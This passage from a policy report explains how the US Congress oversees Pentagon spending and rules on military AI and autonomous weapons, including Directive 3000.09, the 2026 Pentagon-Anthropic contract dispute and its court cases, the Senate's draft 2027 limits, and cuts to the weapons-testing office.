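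The appropriations act divides the money into accounts, including several for research. The Pentagon splits its research spending into eight types of activity, from basic research to improvements in equipment already in use, and then into hundreds of smaller lines called programme elements. For each element, it sends Congress a description of past and planned work. A committee that had doubts about a line for target recognition software could cut it, or withhold part of the money until the Pentagon delivered a test plan. During the year, the Pentagon normally asks the defence committees for approval before it moves large sums between lines.

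This is much finer control than the European Parliament has over the European Defence Fund, where members vote on a yearly total. But a budget description lists goals and sums, and seldom specifies the mix of vehicles on a test range. The system also depends on Congress passing its bills. In fiscal year 2025, the armed forces operated under a stopgap law for the whole year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A stopgap law mostly continues the previous year's funding and contains far fewer instructions about individual budget lines.

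The budget has no single line for AI. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, counted at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016. That figure leaves out secret programmes and those whose use of AI is unclear. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion in 2026 alone for autonomous weapons and similar systems.

Congress also has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In June 2023 the GAO found that many parts of the Department of Defense were already buying or developing AI without department-wide guidance on how to buy it. The GAO's recommendations do not bind the department, just as those of the European Court of Auditors do not bind the Commission. But committees can request a GAO audit, and Congress can order one by law, whereas the European Parliament can only suggest an audit to the Court. Committees can also compel officials to testify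 at hearings.

### What the Pentagon asks universities to study

Part of the research money goes to universities through public calls for proposals. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined the calls the Department of Defense issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from a government website, kept the 9,292 from the department, and then kept only PDF files, which left 7,187.

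The researchers used software to help them choose documents to read closely. They built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters to find programmes that the department repeats every year, and ran a topic model, which sorts text into themes by the words that tend to occur together. They did not try to measure how common each kind of call was, and they describe their analysis as indicative.

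Many of the calls for "basic research", which the department defines as work without specific applications in mind, nevertheless name a military use. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship is for "blue sky" ideas that also relate to long-term national security needs. A call for historically black colleges mentions that laser sensing could support artillery targeting. The Air Force's munitions researchers asked for ways to train recognition software on synthetic targets so that it works on real ones, one of the main difficulties in building a tank recogniser.

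Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem". A funding call praises recent progress, then names a remaining obstacle to justify another round of funding. They conclude that the label "basic research" lets academics see their work as remote from war while the calls steer it towards military aims.

The study's evidence is strong on the wording of the calls and weaker on their effect. It does not follow the resulting grants, so it cannot show whether professors changed their research or only their applications. It also does not compare these calls with civilian ones, which may steer researchers just as much. Its best evidence of dependence is that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the department. The university counts Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because it did not arm the vehicle.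 By the same reasoning, the self-driving functions of Milrem's ground robot would count as non-weapons research, even though a customer can add a gun to the robot.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that university laboratories could come under military secrecy rules that limit publication and cooperation with foreign scientists. They do not measure how often this happens.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

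The Pentagon has had an internal rule, Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons since 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive distinguishes lethal autonomous weapons from weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, and from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

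All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is broader than control, so an officer who decides to send drones into a valley for an hour, under suitable rules and knowing the drones' limits, might exercise enough judgment even though the drones choose their own targets. A government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon.

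The directive is stricter about testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot keep within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the armed forces must test it again. An army should therefore discover if retraining its tank recogniser has raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent before it uses the new version. The directive does not set a maximum error rate, so officials would still have to decide whether 3 percent was acceptable.

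Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials at two stages. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". All of these officials belong to the executive branch.

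The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it might not cover a reconnaissance drone that labels vehicles and sends their positions to an artillery unit. The drone's makers could likewise avoid the weapon questions in the EU's ethics review. The senior review also begins too late to influence early research. A university team could choose the training pictures for an image-recognition system years before any of the three officials had to consider the system.

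### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has required the Pentagon to report on how it applies the directive's requirements, adding a reporting duty in each of three successive authorisation acts. Congress did not write the directive and has not made those requirements law.

| Law | What the Pentagon must send to the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Act for 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
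| Act for 2025, section 1066 | A report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Act for 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive | Within 30 days |

Section 1066 calls for a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The 2026 act added legal reviews to what the report must cover, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project that tracks AI policy. Congress can therefore ask about the findings of these reviews, which states party to Additional Protocol I have no duty to publish.

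The duty to report waivers is now permanent law. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*, the Pentagon must give "written notification of any waiver under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" or "any successor directive". The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex.

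These duties give Congress information that no parliament in the EU receives about the Fund's projects. But the information goes to the committees, the Congressional Research Service mentions no duty to publish it, and little has reached the public. In March 2026, fifteen months after Congress ordered the yearly report, the Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

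The reports also do not let Congress stop a weapon directly. If the deputy secretary waived the review for an urgently needed drone, the armed forces could use it for up to a month before the committees had to be told. Members who objected could then question officials or refuse money in the next budget. The Budget Committee in Berlin, by contrast, could have refused the German attack drones before the ministry ordered any.

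A larger weakness is that the Pentagon can change the directive itself. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite, and the department does not appear to have published one yet. The department would have to explain the changes to Congress, but could do so up to 30 days after making them. If the new version dropped the senior review, officials would have nothing to waive and Congress would receive no more waiver notices. The words "any successor directive" do not prevent this. The yearly report would continue, because it covers approvals and deployments under a separate law.

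### Industrial money and what Congress sees of it

The Pentagon also supports defence technology with financial tools that give Congress much less detail than the yearly research budget.

| Route | What it does | What Congress decides or sees |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreements | Pay for research and prototypes outside most procurement rules | Votes the research money; got advance notice in 2025 only of prototype agreements above $500 million |
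| Office of Strategic Capital | Lends to companies and guarantees their loans | Votes money for expected losses and a ceiling on lending |
| Equity stakes | Make the government a shareholder | No vote on each purchase |
| Defense Production Act | Puts government orders first and finances production | Must renew most of the act periodically |
| 2025 reconciliation act | Adds about $150 billion for defence | Voted the sums, with few conditions |

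Other transaction agreements are contracts that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules, mainly to attract technology companies that do not usually work for the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic described its award as an other transaction agreement. Together the awards could reach $800 million, but each was far below the threshold for advance notice to Congress. A successful prototype can also lead to a production contract without another competition.

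The Pentagon set up the Office of Strategic Capital in 2022. Its first call for loan applications covered fields such as autonomous mobile robots and computing equipment. Because borrowers are supposed to repay their loans, Congress votes mainly on the cost of expected losses. The reconciliation act provided $500 million to support up to $100 billion in lending, or up to $200 for each dollar voted, mostly for critical minerals and related industries. Congress debates which fields the Office may support, but officials choose the companies. For the following year's defence bill, a draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* would have added nuclear energy to the technologies the Office can invest in.

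In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million in shares of MP Materials, a rare earths producer, which made it the company's largest shareholder. Rare earth magnets go into drone motors, but they don't raise the questions about targeting that software does. If the Pentagon bought a similar stake in a maker of target recognition software, it would be customer, tester and part-owner at once, and would lose money if its own testers found the product dangerous. Congress could hold a hearing about such a purchase, but would not normally vote on it beforehand.

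The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first and lets the government finance production. The Senate banking committee and the House financial services committee oversee the act, while the armed services committees receive the reports on autonomous weapons. The European Parliament similarly divides defence and industry between SEDE and ITRE.

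The 2025 reconciliation act, a budget law that the Senate could pass with a simple majority, includes $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems. Congress voted on this money, but the Senate's rules for such laws exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. Members would therefore have struggled to require the AI to be tested on civilian traffic in the same law. The money remains available until 2029, so the Pentagon also depends less on the yearly bills in which Congress could set such a condition. The Senate Appropriations Committee has criticised reliance on "one-time infusions of cash", though mainly because defence planning needs steady funding.

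### A company sets limits on its own model

One of the four AI contracts led to a public dispute in 2026 over who decides how the armed forces can use a commercial model. The department had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The company set these limits itself, and Congress had passed no law on how the department may use AI models or how reliable they must be.

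In January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's opinion, gives the most detailed account of what followed. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. A senior Pentagon official wrote that the episode raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange.

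On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) reported that he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. Anthropic also stood to lose its $200 million contract. Whether the act allows a government to force a company to remove limits from a model is an open legal question. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons may become critical for national defence.

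The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government did not use the Defense Production Act. After threatening to compel Anthropic to supply its model, it now excluded the model as a danger, but it still wanted the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the department replaced it.

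OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. It accepted the clause on lawful purposes and reportedly negotiated limits on domestic surveillance and on directing fully autonomous weapons. A University of Oxford commentary notes that the contract is not public and that the two sides negotiated its safeguards without congressional oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that OpenAI has said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model on classified networks may never learn of a breach.

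The Pentagon and Anthropic's supporters both make a serious argument about democracy. The Pentagon holds that an elected government, not a private company, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. The groups that wrote to Congress about the dispute in February partly agreed. In their letter, reported in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), they objected that Americans should not need a company as "the last line of defense for their constitutional rights" and concluded that Congress should set the limits. They asked Congress to summon Hegseth, demand documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and require regular reports.

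### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic through two designations, one under section 3252 of the law on the armed forces and the other under a 2018 act on the security of government supply chains, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company had to challenge each designation in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California suspended the measures against Anthropic that were before her, and on 27 August she ruled against them (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found retaliation for the company's public criticism and no credible security threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. According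 to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), a customer can reject a supplier's terms, but the government cannot use its other powers to punish the supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the designation under the 2018 act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the April decision undid the California injunction, but the two orders concerned different designations.

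The appeals court's reasoning matters for other makers of military AI. The 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that any person could "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, and accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions". It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic answered that it has no remote off switch for Claude, but the court pointed out that the company trains every new version and that the Pentagon will need new versions.

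The concern about reliability is legitimate, because an army must know that its software will work during an operation, and a supplier who can alter it has some power over the army. But the majority's definition might also cover safety features. If a company built a tank recogniser that would not pass on a target without an officer's confirmation, and refused to remove that step, the Pentagon could describe the refusal as a risk that the company would deny a function. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, but a cautious company might leave out the confirmation step anyway.

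Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised a related objection in her dissent. She read "manipulate" more narrowly because the surrounding words in the act, such as "sabotage", describe deliberate subversion, so in her view the act does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

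The majority also rejected the company's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its views on AI regulation, finding that the Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term. It left the balance of risks to the executive, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" that balance. The judges were interpreting a power that Congress had granted, so Congress could narrow the definition or decide the balance itself.

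Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

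As with the SAFE loans in Europe, the decision took effect while the judges were still considering it. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended in early September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits on military use, because the Pentagon could buy other models.

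### Congress drafts its own limits

The dispute took place during a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, described in Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Several senators, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI in the spring of 2026. The most influential was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of it into the draft authorisation act for 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June.

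The draft is no ban. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports. But it would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including the senior review, so the Pentagon could no longer drop that review by rewriting its own rule. It would also add several requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
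- The system must record the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The department must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The second and third requirements would give overseers evidence that they cannot get under any European law on the Fund. If target-recognition software mistook a lorry for a tank and an officer stopped the attack, nobody would be hurt and there might be no public record. Under the draft, the near miss would be logged in a database, and investigators could look up why the software had chosen the lorry. But the department would keep the database, and members of Congress would still have to ask for its contents.

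The House version is weaker. It instructs the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues but leaves most of the details to the department. The Senate's requirements become law only if both chambers accept them in the final act. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills, although surveillance was one of the two uses at issue in the Anthropic dispute.

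### Fewer people to test the weapons

The Senate draft would require the director of the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone independent of the weapon developers would judge the tests. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. By law, a major weapons programme cannot move to full production until the director has reported on whether its tests were adequate and the weapon was effective.

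In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work elsewhere in the department and that the change would save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

The armed services carry out most tests themselves, so testing can continue with a smaller office. Some duplication is also unavoidable if the office is to review tests independently. The cut will probably matter most for AI because the directive requires new tests whenever learning changes how a system operates. If the armed forces updated twenty such weapons every month, the office's 46 people would have to follow 240 rounds of testing a year, in addition to tests of ships, aircraft and missiles. They would have to accept most of the developers' results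 without checking them.

Congress can reverse part of this. The testing office has its own account in the yearly appropriations act, so members can vote it more money than the Pentagon requested. Making the secretary rehire experienced testers is harder, and a new machine learning specialist would need time to learn military subjects such as how armies hide their tanks.
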